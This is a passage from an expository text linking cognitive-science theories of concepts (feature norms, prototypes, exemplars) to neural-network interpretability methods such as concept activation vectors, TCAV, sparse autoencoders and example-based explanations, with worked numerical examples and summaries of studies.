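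This is a concept direction defined by opposite words instead of example pictures. The linear map in the previous example also gives each feature a direction, such as (4, −1) for feathers, but that direction comes from fitting human data.

Grand and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by danger or clothing by cost, against ratings from 25 people each. The median correlation was 0.47, or 0.61 after adjusting for how much the raters disagreed among themselves. Correlations ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. Both ends of the line mattered, since the median correlation fell to 0.18 with only the "more" words, such as "large", and to 0 with only the "less" words. The nine lines for one feature were also far from parallel. On average, each made an angle of about 57 degrees with the mean of the other eight, so "size"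 corresponds to several loosely aligned directions in this space.

### Predicting nonsense

Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, asked whether accurately predicting a feature from embeddings is evidence that the embeddings encode it. They mapped the embeddings that BERT assigns before any of its layers process the sentence to the McRae, Buchanan and Binder norms. They used the two most common mapping methods, partial least squares regression (which is linear) and a small neural network. Both compress the embedding to a few dimensions before predicting the features.

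Researchers had mostly preferred the regression in earlier studies. Herasimchyk and colleagues attributed its advantage to overfitting, because those studies typically allowed 50 to 300 compressed dimensions. With 300 dimensions on the McRae norms, the regression scored 0.79 on its training words and 0.24 on new ones. The best number of dimensions was 25, and with well-chosen settings the two methods performed almost equally.

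For the McRae and Buchanan lists, the study measured accuracy with F1, which compares the ten features predicted most strongly for a word with the features people listed for it. For a word with thirteen listed features, an F1 of 0.25 means that about three of the ten are right. For the Binder ratings, the study used the rank correlation between predicted and real ratings. It then replaced the real features with various kinds of nonsense.

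| What the map predicts | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real features, from the norm itself | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Random features, as many per word as before | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Difference in length between word and feature name | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers throughout | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

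The second row estimates the best possible score, since the input already contains the answer. That score is very low for the listing norms, partly because 67% of McRae's features each belong to only one word. If that word is in the training set, the feature is never tested, and if it is in the test set, the map has had no example to learn from.

The random features in the third row have nothing to do with the words, so embeddings can't contain them. The map still scored 0.10 on the McRae norms, most likely because some features are more common than others and a map can score points by predicting the most common ones for every word.

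In a further test, Herasimchyk and colleagues corrupted only the category names in the McRae norms. For "raven", they replaced "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" with three random categories, which could be "fruit", "musical instrument" and "building". F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They find this surprising, because embeddings are known to reflect such categories. It seems less surprising given that a McRae word has about thirteen features, most of which were unchanged.

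Most strikingly, the map predicted differences in name length about as well as it predicted the real ratings. The value for "dog" on "Taste", for example, is 2, because the names have three and five letters. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect that the many tied ranks explain the map's success. Another likely reason is that the ranking of features hardly depends on the word. "Consequential" has thirteen letters, so it comes near the top for "dog", "raven" and almost any other word, and a map could do well by giving every word the same ranking.

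A high score in an earlier study is therefore no longer enough to support the claim that embeddings encode a feature. Researchers also cannot compare scores from different norms. BERT scores 0.74 on Binder and only 0.25 on McRae, but these are 82% and 93% of the best possible scores, so relative to what is achievable it does better on McRae. Comparing several models on the same norm is safer, because the limits of the data are the same for each model.

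### Controls that answer the objection

Herasimchyk and colleagues also compared each word's ten nearest neighbours in the predicted features with its ten nearest neighbours in the norm. On McRae, 37% of the neighbours matched, against 19% for random features. On Binder, 56% matched, against 19% for random features and 30% for name lengths. They conclude that words with similar embeddings also have similar features in the norms, but that the maps can't show which properties make the words similar. For example, two animals have similar embeddings and share many features, but both facts could follow from their being animals.

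They tested only BERT's initial embeddings, but Turton and colleagues found that most Binder features are easier to predict from later layers. Using later layers might raise the real scores, but controls would still be needed.

The simplest control is to report how far real features outscore nonsense features with the same statistical shape. On McRae that gap is 0.15, which is more informative than the 0.25. A second control is to score each feature across words instead of ranking features within a word. Turton and colleagues did this, and under their measure a map that gives every word the same rating for a feature scores about zero. The name-length result therefore does not directly undermine theirs.

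Neither control rules out predictions that rest on broad categories. Ruling them out requires comparing items within one category, as semantic projection does. Knowing that whales and mice are both animals doesn't help order them by size. A similar test for a feature norm would check whether the map separates white birds from other birds.

Researchers can also keep the word fixed and change its sentence. Chronis and colleagues compared "days" in "a beautiful three days in London" with "days" in "three beautiful days". Linguists had argued that the first phrase treats the days as a single unit of measurement, and the predicted values for "measure" and "unit" were higher there. The word's usual category can't explain this difference, because both phrases use the same word. But the map still learned "measure" from whole words, so the higher values may reflect a general resemblance to words like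 "mile".

Researchers still use these maps to describe changes of meaning. In *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) mapped BERT vectors from texts of the 1910s and 2000s to Binder's dimensions. "Terrific" rose on "Pleasant" and fell on "Harm", which fits the dictionary record of its change from "causing terror" to "amazing". Because the dictionary played no part in fitting the map, this agreement is better evidence than held-out accuracy, though a few well-known words are a small sample.

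Even with all these controls, a successful map shows only that a vector contains information about a feature. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers would have to change the vector and see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

### Which theory of concepts the norms assume

Feature-listing norms are closest to prototype theory, because they summarize each word's category as a set of weighted features, none of which has to be necessary. Chronis and colleagues describe the McRae and Buchanan norms as representing "salient or prototypical meanings".

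The weights measure how readily a property comes to mind, not how many people believe it. In the data of Devereux and colleagues, only two people mentioned a turtle's head. Both had apparently written "small head", which the rule for splitting compound answers turned into "has head". McRae's minimum of five people would have excluded the feature. A zero in the norms often means that a property was too obvious to mention. *Principled connections guide semantic feature production* proposes that the features people recall first and most often reflect generalisations about what is normal for the kind. For example, people tend to recall that scissors cut things but not that they have handles.

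Many definitions begin with a broader category, as when a bachelor is defined as a *man* who is unmarried. Researchers usually remove this kind of information before analysing a norm, deleting answers such as "is a bird", because they don't regard category names as true features. Antal and de Almeida (2026) criticise this practice in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, and collected category names separately, from 100 people per object.

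They also showed people pictures instead of words, which can lead people to describe the particular example shown rather than a typical one. In an earlier picture-based norm, people who saw a basket full of toys wrote "has toys", which is true of that basket but not of baskets in general.

NOVA is further from prototype theory because its final table records only whether a feature is true of a word, which is the format formal concept analysis starts from. The table still doesn't contain definitions, because the researchers told their human judges to count a property as true if it is sometimes true, as "brown" is of dogs.

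All these norms give each word one fixed set of values. Kolling and colleagues had 921 people rate properties of words alone and in sentences written to strengthen or weaken the property. For example, "knife" suggests harm in a sentence about a cut finger but not in one about chopping vegetables. The average rating was 3.23 for words alone, 4.23 in the strengthening sentences and 2.67 in the weakening ones. A map fitted to a norm therefore learns what people say about a word without context.

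## Concepts as prototypes, and directions in activation space

A feature norm lists what people associate with a category, but it doesn't explain why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that an item is typical of its category if it shares many attributes with the other members and few with members of other categories. Their proposal became the starting point of prototype theory, and its mathematics is nearly the same as that of a concept direction in a neural network.

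### Family resemblance as a number

Rosch and Mervis illustrate Wittgenstein's idea with items of the form AB, BC, CD and DE, where the letters stand for attributes. Each item shares an attribute with a neighbour, but no attribute occurs in all four.

To see whether real categories look like this, they took twenty members of each of six categories, such as furniture (from chairs to telephones), fruit and weapons. They gave 400 students six words each, with a minute and a half per word to list attributes, so twenty students described each item. Two judges then deleted clearly false attributes and added obvious ones that nobody had listed. Four categories had only one attribute shared by all twenty members, and two had none. Some of these shared attributes were uninformative, such as "you eat it" for fruit.

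An attribute's weight is the number of members that have it, and an item's family resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. In the four-item example, B, C and D each have a weight of 2, while A and E have a weight of 1, so BC and CD score 4, and AB and DE score 3. Across the real categories, these scores correlated highly with typicality ratings from an earlier study. Items that also belonged to other categories, or shared attributes with them, tended to be less typical.

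These correlations can't show whether overlapping attributes cause typicality, so Rosch and Mervis also taught people invented categories of letter strings. People learned a string more easily, identified it faster and rated it as more typical when it shared more letters with other members of its own category and fewer with members of the contrasting one.

If **x** is an item's row of ones and zeros, and **m** is the average row of the category's *n* members, the item's family resemblance score equals *n*(**x** · **m**). Family resemblance is therefore an inner product with the category's average, which makes it a position along a direction. The score is also the sum of the attributes that the item shares with each member, so it fits exemplar theory equally well. Rosch and Mervis said that they were describing the structure of categories, not the process by which people learn or use them.

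### What typicality predicts

Typicality ratings matter because they predict how people perform on other tasks. Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, reports that they predict how quickly people verify sentences such as "A robin is a bird". People also learn typical members more easily and more readily generalize from them to the rest of the category.

Typicality also predicts disagreement about category membership. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, asked thirty students to make 540 membership decisions in each of two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and gave the same answers the second time. On moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers in the second session.

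A simple account of these results is that people compare an item with a summary of the category and accept it if the similarity passes a threshold. Near the threshold, small fluctuations change the answer. Hampton defends a model of this kind, in which similarity depends on how many of the prototype's features an item has, weighted by their importance. It works better for artifacts than for animals. When he changed a described building's features from those of a church to those of an art gallery, people's acceptance of one label rose as their acceptance of the other fell. But they judged a whale more typical of fish, and a seahorse less typical, than its membership would suggest. For biological kinds, people apparently defer to biology about membership but judge typicality by similarity.

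When an item could belong to either of two categories, the usual rule is to choose the one with the nearer prototype. As Hampton recounts, Michael Posner and Steven Keele tested how people learn categories in 1968, using random patterns of nine dots. They made two prototype patterns and distorted each one to produce the members of its category. People who had seen only the distorted patterns could easily classify the prototypes. This fits the idea that people form a summary of each category, but people who remembered the distorted patterns could also classify a prototype by its similarity to many of them.

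### From a concept vector to a TCAV score

TCAV uses a concept activation vector to test whether the concept affects the network's predictions. Once researchers have a CAV for stripes at layer *l*, the procedure of Kim and colleagues for the class "zebra" has these steps:

1. Scale the CAV to length 1, pointing towards the stripes, and call it **v**.
2. Take a zebra picture *x* and let *h* be the part of the network that turns the activations of layer *l* into the score for "zebra". Calculate how fast this score changes as the activations move a tiny distance along **v**. This is the directional derivative *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*ₗ(*x*)) · **v**.
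3. Repeat this for every zebra picture. The TCAV score is the fraction for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

Suppose the CAV points along (3, 1), and three zebra pictures have the gradients (2, 0), (1, −2) and (−1, 1). Without scaling, which doesn't affect the signs, the sensitivities are 6, 1 and −2. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.67. The score doesn't reflect that the first sensitivity is six times the second.

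This goes further than showing that activations contain information about stripes, because the gradient depends on what the rest of the network does with those activations. But the gradient gives only the effect of a very small change, and a larger change might have a different effect.

A classifier will also produce a vector when the "concept" is a random set of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs, typically 500, each against a new random set, and test whether the TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. They can also replace the random pictures with related concepts, for example by training "striped" against a mixture of dotted and meshed textures, to get what they call a relative CAV.

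### Two averages make a direction

The nearest-prototype rule leads directly to a vector of this kind. Let **p** be the average activation vector of the concept's examples and **q** the average of the negative examples. A new activation vector **a** belongs to the concept if it is closer to **p**:

‖**a** − **p**‖² < ‖**a** − **q**‖².

Expanding both sides gives ‖**a**‖² − 2**a** · **p** + ‖**p**‖² on the left, and the same with **q** on the right. The term ‖**a**‖² cancels, and what remains is

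**a** · (**p** − **q**) > (‖**p**‖² − ‖**q**‖²) / 2.

Comparing the squared distances gives a linear rule. Its boundary is flat, passes through the midpoint between the averages, and is perpendicular to the difference between them. With **p** = (4, 2) and **q** = (1, 1), the direction is (3, 1) and an input belongs to the concept if 3*a*₁ + *a*₂ > 9. A CAV calculated as a difference of means is therefore a model with two prototypes, provided that the boundary lies at the midpoint. The negative average acts as the prototype of a rival category.

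Researchers currently use several estimators, and not all of them rest on averages.

| Estimator | How it finds the vector | Relation to prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Subtracts the negative average from the concept's average | Two prototypes, ordinary distance |
| FastCAV | Subtracts the average of all the examples from the concept's average | The same direction |
| Fisher discriminant | Adjusts the difference of means for how the examples spread | Two prototypes, distance adjusted for spread |
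| Linear support vector machine | Finds the boundary with the widest margin between the sets | Depends on the examples nearest the boundary |
| Logistic regression | Fits the probability that an example shows the concept | No averages required |

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) shows that its estimator matches the Fisher discriminant if both sets follow bell-shaped distributions that spread equally in every direction. Even without that assumption, the estimator has the same direction as the plain difference of means. With *n* concept examples and *r* random ones, the average of all of them is (*n***p** + *r***q**) / (*n* + *r*). Subtracting this from **p** leaves (**p** − **q**) multiplied by *r* / (*n* + *r*), a positive number, so the direction doesn't depend on *n* or *r*. Only the position of the boundary changes when the sets differ in size.

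The support vector machine is the exception. Hampton describes prototypes as representing a concept by its central tendency, not by its boundary conditions. A support vector machine does almost the opposite, since moving a doubtful example of stripes can tilt the vector, while moving a clear one slightly changes nothing. Any flat boundary can be described by two points that are mirror images across it, so such a description isn't enough to make a model a prototype model. The points must also summarise the two categories.

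In practice the difference may be small. Activation spaces have so many dimensions, and the example sets so few pictures, that most pictures end up near the boundary and influence the support vector machine. Schmalwasser and colleagues confirmed this on several networks. FastCAV also produced similar vectors and ran 46 times faster on average. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) use the difference of means in *ConEx*, a method for showing where in a picture a concept appears, because earlier work found that classifiers such as support vector machines were more sensitive to outliers and to the selection of examples.

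### Why averages work well in last layers

A pattern called neural collapse gives a specific reason to expect averages to work in the last layers of a classifier. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described it in 2020, and it appears when training continues after the network classifies its training examples correctly. In the last layer, the examples of each class gather ever more tightly around their average, and the averages of the different classes spread out at equal angles. The weights of the output layer line up with these averages, until the network's decision is the same as choosing the class with the nearest average.

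This describes the nearest-prototype rule, but full collapse would be a poor model of human categories. If every bird had exactly the same activations as the average bird, the layer would represent a penguin as just as typical a bird as a robin. The pattern also concerns the classes that the network learned to tell apart. It gives no reason to expect "striped" to cluster around an average when the labels were animals.

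In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) report results consistent with this limit. They averaged the last-layer activations of 100 images per class in two image networks and compared individual images with the averages. Images of cats, dogs and cars each resembled their own class average most. Microscopy images and rangoli (a South Asian decorative art), which were not among the training classes, had much less consistent activations. An average can still be calculated for an unfamiliar concept, but it may not summarise the individual images well.

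### Too much of a good thing

A prototype is a point, and an input's score along a direction can keep rising as the input moves past that point. If a concept's positive examples average (4, 2), which is its prototype, and the negative examples average (1, 1), the direction from the second average to the first is (3, 1). The prototype scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14 along this direction. An input at (8, 4) scores 28, so by that score it is twice as good an example as the prototype. But it is about 4.5 away from the prototype, while the average of the negative examples is only about 3.2 away.

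The classification is unaffected, because (8, 4) is still nearer to the concept's average than to the other average. But position along the direction no longer works as a typicality rating. Kim and colleagues rank pictures by their angle to the CAV, which only partly avoids the problem. The angle gives (8, 4) and (4, 2) the same rank, since they lie on the same line through the origin, and it ranks (30, 10) above both.

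Family resemblance scores have a milder version of this problem, because extra attributes can only raise an item's score. ConEx instead caps the score, dividing the strength of a concept at each place in an image by the highest value that the concept's average reaches and counting anything above 1 as 1. An extreme activation therefore can't count as more than typical, but it doesn't count as less typical either, as it would under a distance measure.

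Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1985 that people also judge examples of some categories by how close they are to an ideal, which can be an extreme. The best example of a food to eat on a diet, for instance, has very few calories, not an average number. A direction in activation space has no endpoint, so it might model concepts of this kind better than a prototype does.

### The choice of negative examples

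What a CAV represents depends on the negative examples as much as the positive ones. If the concept's examples stay the same, with an average of (4, 2), but the negatives average (4, 0) instead of (1, 1), the direction changes from (3, 1) to (0, 2), an angle of about 72 degrees. An input at (1, 5) now counts as an instance of the concept, although it did not before.

A concept activation vector (CAV) depends on the examples it is contrasted with, and Rosch and Mervis likewise define typicality partly by contrast with other categories. They connect typicality with cue validity, the frequency of an attribute in one category divided by its total frequency in all the relevant categories. Having legs is a weak cue for chairs when the other category is tables, and a better one when it is lamps. People seem to know roughly which categories are relevant, but the analyst chooses the contrast for a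 CAV. Using random images from a standard collection is also a choice, because the collection can affect the result. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) cites work in which different collections gave quite different vectors for the same concept.

Their own study examines the remaining source of variation, the differences between random samples from the same collection. They prove that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, and they found the same pattern in tests on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. They also compared the estimators' computing times on tabular data, where the difference of means gave the most stable vectors for any given time.

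TCAV scores don't always settle in the same way, because they depend only on the signs of the sensitivities. In the zebra example, suppose a new random sample changes the CAV from (3, 1) to (3, 2). The sensitivity of the picture with the gradient (1, −2) then changes from 1 to −1, and the TCAV score falls from 0.67 to 0.33. If a picture's sensitivity is close to zero, its sign may keep changing however many random examples are added. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores of several runs with modest samples. Averaging makes the score reproducible, but it can't correct for a poorly chosen collection of random examples, since every run samples from the same collection.

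### When the averages coincide

Some concepts don't have a usable difference of means. Among the eight utensils, the spoons and the non-spoons have the same average, so the difference is (0, 0), which has no direction. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine don't help, because for two groups of equal size with the same average, they do no better than a vector of zeros. An analyst who samples only some of the utensils will get a vector, but it will depend on which ones were sampled.

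Ponde and colleagues found almost no separation between hate speech and other tweets in the last-layer activations of two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT. They took 100 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech and 100 that they had not, all from the 2020 US election, and averaged the activations over each tweet. They then divided the average distance between the two groups by the average distance within them, so a value of 1 means no separation. The result was 1.012 for both models. When they compared sentences about computer science with sentences about Shakespeare, it was 1.41 and 1.49 for the two models.

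These models may still have a hate speech direction. Distances average over thousands of dimensions, so they can hide a small difference in a few of them that a classifier might find. Annotators also disagree about hate speech, so unreliable labels could have blurred a real difference. The groups could differ in spread instead of position, as the spoons do, but the evidence for that was weak. The difference in spread was statistically significant in GPT-OSS-20B (*p* = 0.025) but not in BERT (*p* = 0.13).

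Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, lists two assumptions behind any concept vector: a flat boundary can separate the concepts, and the activations for one concept are uniform enough for a single vector to represent them. The spoons violate both assumptions because they form two clusters on opposite sides of the non-spoons.

### Which theory a sparse autoencoder feature assumes

A sparse autoencoder isn't given sets of positive and negative pictures, so its features can't be differences between the averages of sets an analyst chose. In a common design, the autoencoder computes a feature's strength by taking the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's encoder vector and subtracting a threshold. If the result is negative, the strength is zero.

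A feature of this kind looks most like Hampton's threshold model, in which an item belongs to a category if it is similar enough to a single summary, and members can be better or worse. But the feature's vector need not be an average of anything, because training selects it only for how well it helps reconstruct activations. The feature's strength also has no upper limit, which raises the same problem as the input at (8, 4). Below the threshold every input gets exactly zero, so the feature doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete mismatch, whereas people judge bookends to be closer to furniture than cucumbers are.

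The resemblance also depends on whether the features act as directions or as points. Points are more like prototypes, since they have a location. But these points are the corners of the shape that the reconstructions fill, so they are extreme cases rather than averages.

### Pet fish

A guppy is an excellent example of a pet fish, but not a very good example of a pet or of a fish. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised this kind of problem for prototype theory in 1981. In fuzzy logic, where membership comes in degrees, a thing's degree of membership in "A and B" is the lower of its degrees of membership in A and in B. By that rule, a guppy could not be a better example of a pet fish than of a pet.

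Adding concept directions is the obvious alternative in activation space, and an invented set of features shows what it does.

| | Has gills | Has an owner | Cuddly | Lives in the sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish direction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pet direction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guppy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The guppy, the salmon and the dog all score 2 on the sum. Giving one direction more weight doesn't make the guppy score highest, because its score is always halfway between the other two. The animal with the highest score would be a cuddly sea fish with an owner.

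Hampton proposes that people merge the two sets of features and then delete those that don't fit together. Pet fish don't live in oceans and aren't cuddly, so the composite prototype keeps only the gills and the owner. Measured against this composite, the guppy scores 2 and the others score 1. This result depends on the deletion, and adding vectors includes no corresponding step. Choosing what to delete seems to require knowing that an animal with gills can't sit on a sofa, the sort of knowledge the theory-theory emphasises.

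His experiments suggest that people combine features instead of checking membership in two sets. In one group, 54% agreed that a lift is a vehicle, but 82% of another group agreed that it is a machine that is also a vehicle. Similarly, 80% of one group agreed that desk lamps are furniture, but 74% of another agreed that they are household appliances that are *not* furniture.

Adding directions also fails to predict Medin and Shoben's typicality ratings for spoons. If "wooden" contributes a fixed amount to typicality, changing a spoon from metal to wood should affect its rating equally at every size. Instead, the switch to wood raised ratings by 2.46 for large spoons and lowered them by 5.00 for small ones.

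Walker tested whether concept vectors add up in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. If one vector leads from the digit 1 to 2 and another from 2 to 3, their sum should resemble the vector from 1 to 3. It usually did, and more often for vectors he built from pairs of examples on either side of the boundary than for ordinary CAVs. Unscaled differences of means always add up this way, because (**m**₂ − **m**₁) + (**m**₃ − **m**₂) = **m**₃ − **m**₁ whatever the concepts are, so success with them would not be evidence that the network composes concepts. The test also chains replacements of one digit by another, which is a different task from finding something that is both a pet and a fish.

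The problem was to explain how people understand a phrase they have never heard before, without examples to learn from. Training a CAV on pictures of pet fish avoids this problem by supplying the examples.

### Human typicality in language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison with human typicality ratings, in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitised the data from two studies by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which gave them 1,049 items in 34 categories. They tested more than 40 open models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and older static embeddings such as GloVe.

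They first tested whether the models' vectors group items as people do. They used the k-means algorithm to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored the agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

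For typicality, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector of an item, such as "robin", and the vector of its category's name, such as "bird". They then computed the rank correlation between these similarities and the human ratings. With the input embeddings, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and roughly 0.25 to 0.40 for the static embeddings and most other encoder models, which read a whole text at once. It stayed below 0.15 for most decoder models, which predict the next word. The layers that grouped items best did even worse on typicality.

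Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss most of their internal structure. The correlations are low, but the test measures an item's similarity to the vector for the category's name, which may not be the prototype. The vector for "bird" need not be close to the average of the vectors for robins, sparrows and penguins, because people use the general word in different sentences from the specific ones. In a decoder model, the input embedding also hasn't passed through any of the processing layers. A fairer test of prototype theory would measure each item's distance from the average of the other members' vectors.

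The contrast between encoders and decoders is also hard to interpret because the encoders in the sample were fewer and smaller. Shani and colleagues suggest that training for next-word prediction causes the contrast. They may be right, but comparing existing models can't separate the effect of the training objective from the effects of the models' other differences.

Their most quoted claim is that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score each grouping by adding the information needed to identify clusters to the average squared distance between items and their cluster's centre, so a lower score is better. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Some of this advantage probably comes from the method. The models' clusters were found with k-means, which looks for small squared distances. Human categories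 have no vectors of their own, so their distances were presumably measured in a model's space too, which would favour the k-means clusters.

Even a high correlation would not show that a network stores prototypes, because people also rate some even numbers as better examples than others, although "even number" has a definition.

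## Concepts as stored examples, and explanation by example sets

In exemplar theory, people represent a category by its remembered members instead of a summary. The theory can still explain typicality, because a robin resembles many of the birds people remember and a penguin resembles few. Its predictions differ from those of prototype theory when a category's average is a poor guide to its members, as it is for the eight utensils.

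### The context model and its generalisation

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer gave the theory an influential mathematical form, the context model, in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978). It applies to items whose features each have two values, such as red or green. To compare a new item with a remembered one, the model scores each feature 1 if the values match and *s* if they differ, where *s* lies between 0 and 1, and then multiplies the scores. If *s* is 0.2, a memory that differs in one feature has a similarity of 0.2 and a memory that differs in two has a similarity of 0.04, so one memory of the first kind counts as much as five of the second. The predicted probability that a person puts the item in category A is its summed similarity to the members of A, divided by its summed similarity to the members of every category.

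Robert Nosofsky extended the model to features that vary by degrees, in *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship* (1986). His generalized context model, which later became the core of a neural network called ALCOVE, has three steps for a new item *y*:

1. Measure the distance to each remembered item *x*, adding up the differences on each dimension *k*: *d*(*y*, *x*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ |*y*ₖ − *x*ₖ|. The weight *w*ₖ is the attention a person gives to that dimension.
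2. Convert distance into similarity: *s*(*y*, *x*) = exp(−*c* · *d*(*y*, *x*)). The sensitivity *c* determines how steeply similarity falls.
3. Divide the summed similarity to the members of A by the summed similarity to all remembered items.

Step 1 uses city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, like the length of a walk through a grid of streets. Other versions use straight-line distance. The context model is the special case in which every feature is 0 or 1, because a mismatch on feature *k* then multiplies the similarity by exp(−*c* · *w*ₖ), which corresponds to *s*.

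Suppose a person remembers the eight utensils and sees a new one at (2, 1), which is small and mostly metal. Both weights are 1, and so is the sensitivity. (Nosofsky requires the weights to sum to 1, but weights of 0.5 with a sensitivity of 2 give the same numbers.)

| Remembered utensil | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon (1, 1) | 1 | 0.368 |
| Spoon (2, 2) | 1 | 0.368 |
| Spoon (5, 5) | 7 | 0.001 |
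| Spoon (6, 6) | 9 | 0.000 |
| Non-spoon (1, 6) | 6 | 0.002 |
| Non-spoon (2, 5) | 4 | 0.018 |
| Non-spoon (5, 2) | 4 | 0.018 |
| Non-spoon (6, 1) | 4 | 0.018 |

The similarities to the stored spoons add up to 0.737 and those to the non-spoons to 0.057, so the probability of "spoon" is 0.737 / 0.794, or about 0.93. A prototype model cannot tell the two categories apart, because they have the same average.

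The probability depends on the attention weights and the sensitivity. If the person attends only to size, it drops to 0.5, since spoons and non-spoons come in the same sizes. With both weights at 1 and a sensitivity of 0.25, distant utensils count for nearly as much as close ones and the probability is 0.58. With a very high sensitivity, only the nearest remembered utensils affect the probability.

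### Experiments for and against exemplars

Medin and Schaffer designed categories for which the two theories disagree. Each item had four features, written here as 1 or 0.

| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| 1110 | 1100 |
| 1010 | 0110 |
| 1011 | 0001 |
| 1101 | 0000 |
| 0111 | |

The prototype of A is 1111, the most common value of each feature. The item 1110 matches it on three features and 1010 on two, so a prototype model predicts that 1110 is at least as easy to learn as 1010, however it weights the features. But 1010 is one feature away from two other members of A and from no member of B. The item 1110 is one feature away from one other member of A and two members of B. With *s* set to 0.2 for every feature, the context model gives 1010 a 92% chance of being called an A and 1110 a 76% chance. People made fewer mistakes on 1010, as the context model predicted.

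Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) report in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* that laboratory findings have largely favoured exemplar models. People can learn categories with complicated boundaries with enough training, and an exemplar model can reproduce a boundary of any shape.

Critics replied that the experiments encouraged memorising. In Medin and Schaffer's design, people see the same nine items repeatedly and may well end up remembering them. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda, in *Prototypes in the Mist* (1998), fitted prototype and exemplar models to successive stages of learning. For larger categories with a clear family resemblance, the prototype model fitted better at first, but its advantage shrank as people saw the same items again.

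They also suspected that the exemplar model fit the data by memorising the trained items rather than by capturing people's knowledge of the category. At high sensitivity, a trained item resembles itself perfectly and other items hardly at all, so the model can get every trained item right by storing its label. In 2000, Smith and Minda reanalysed thirty sets of results from the nine-item design and argued that a prototype model did about as well once they added memory for the trained items. Nosofsky and Safa Zaki answered in 2002 that some of the comparisons had put the exemplar model at a disadvantage by leaving out an exponent, γ, which raises each category's summed similarity to a power and so controls how consistently the model chooses the likelier category. With the exponent restored, the exemplar model again did better.

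People seem able to classify by remembering individual items when a category is small and irregular. The experiments provide much less evidence about a category like "bird", where a person has seen thousands of members, most of them only once.

### Nearest training cases as explanations

In explainable AI, the method closest to exemplar theory is explanation by similar examples. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes the basic procedure, which explains a network's prediction for an input by finding the closest training inputs and showing them to the user. For example, a doctor who asks why a network flagged a scan would see the most similar scans from the training data.

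Finding the closest examples requires a distance measure, and researchers have chosen measures in ways that parallel the generalized context model. Distances between raw inputs reveal little about the network, so Caruana and colleagues proposed measuring straight-line distance between activations in the last hidden layer. Other researchers keep the input features but weight them by how much they matter to the trained network. Some of these methods use the same weights for all inputs, as Nosofsky's model does within a task, while others vary them from input to input.

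In exemplar theory, comparing an item with stored examples produces its classification, whereas a network usually produces its label in some other way and the nearest cases are found afterward. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) represents the network being explained as *xW* + *b*, where *x* is the image's activation vector and *W* and *b* belong to a final linear layer. The method retrieves the 50 training images with the nearest activation vectors and searches them for the patch that best matches an important patch of the test image. In one case, the network had mistaken a leopard for a cheetah, and the method displayed three patches of the leopard beside similar patches of training cheetahs.

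The linear layer doesn't compare the leopard with any cheetahs from training, although Kenny and colleagues describe the network as being reminded of them. If someone deleted all the training images, the network would still classify the leopard as a cheetah, but nobody could produce the explanation. The training images did influence the classification, but only by helping to set the weights.

A case-based reasoning system does make the comparison, because it reaches its answer from the cases it retrieves. Researchers sometimes build one as a "twin" of a network and use its cases to explain the network's predictions. The twin is an exemplar model, so how much we can learn about the network from it depends on how well the two agree. Poché and colleagues point out that methods don't always check whether the network gives a retrieved example the same label as the input, and an example with a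 different label is more confusing than helpful.

They also note that people may not see why the examples are similar. If the input and its neighbour are both red and round, a person may think the network relied on colour when it relied on shape. The weights in the generalized context model would show which feature mattered, but a pair of pictures doesn't include them. Highlighting the relevant parts may help. In the user study by Kenny and colleagues, highlighted patches improved people's sense of whether the network was right about ambiguous images, but the same neighbours without highlighting did not.

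### Examples that a method throws away

Examples can also specify a concept. According to Poché and colleagues, showing examples is the easiest way to communicate a concept that has no label. Exemplar theory uses the stored examples in every later classification, but most explanation methods that start from a set of images do not. TCAV, for instance, no longer uses its images once it has fitted a vector to them.

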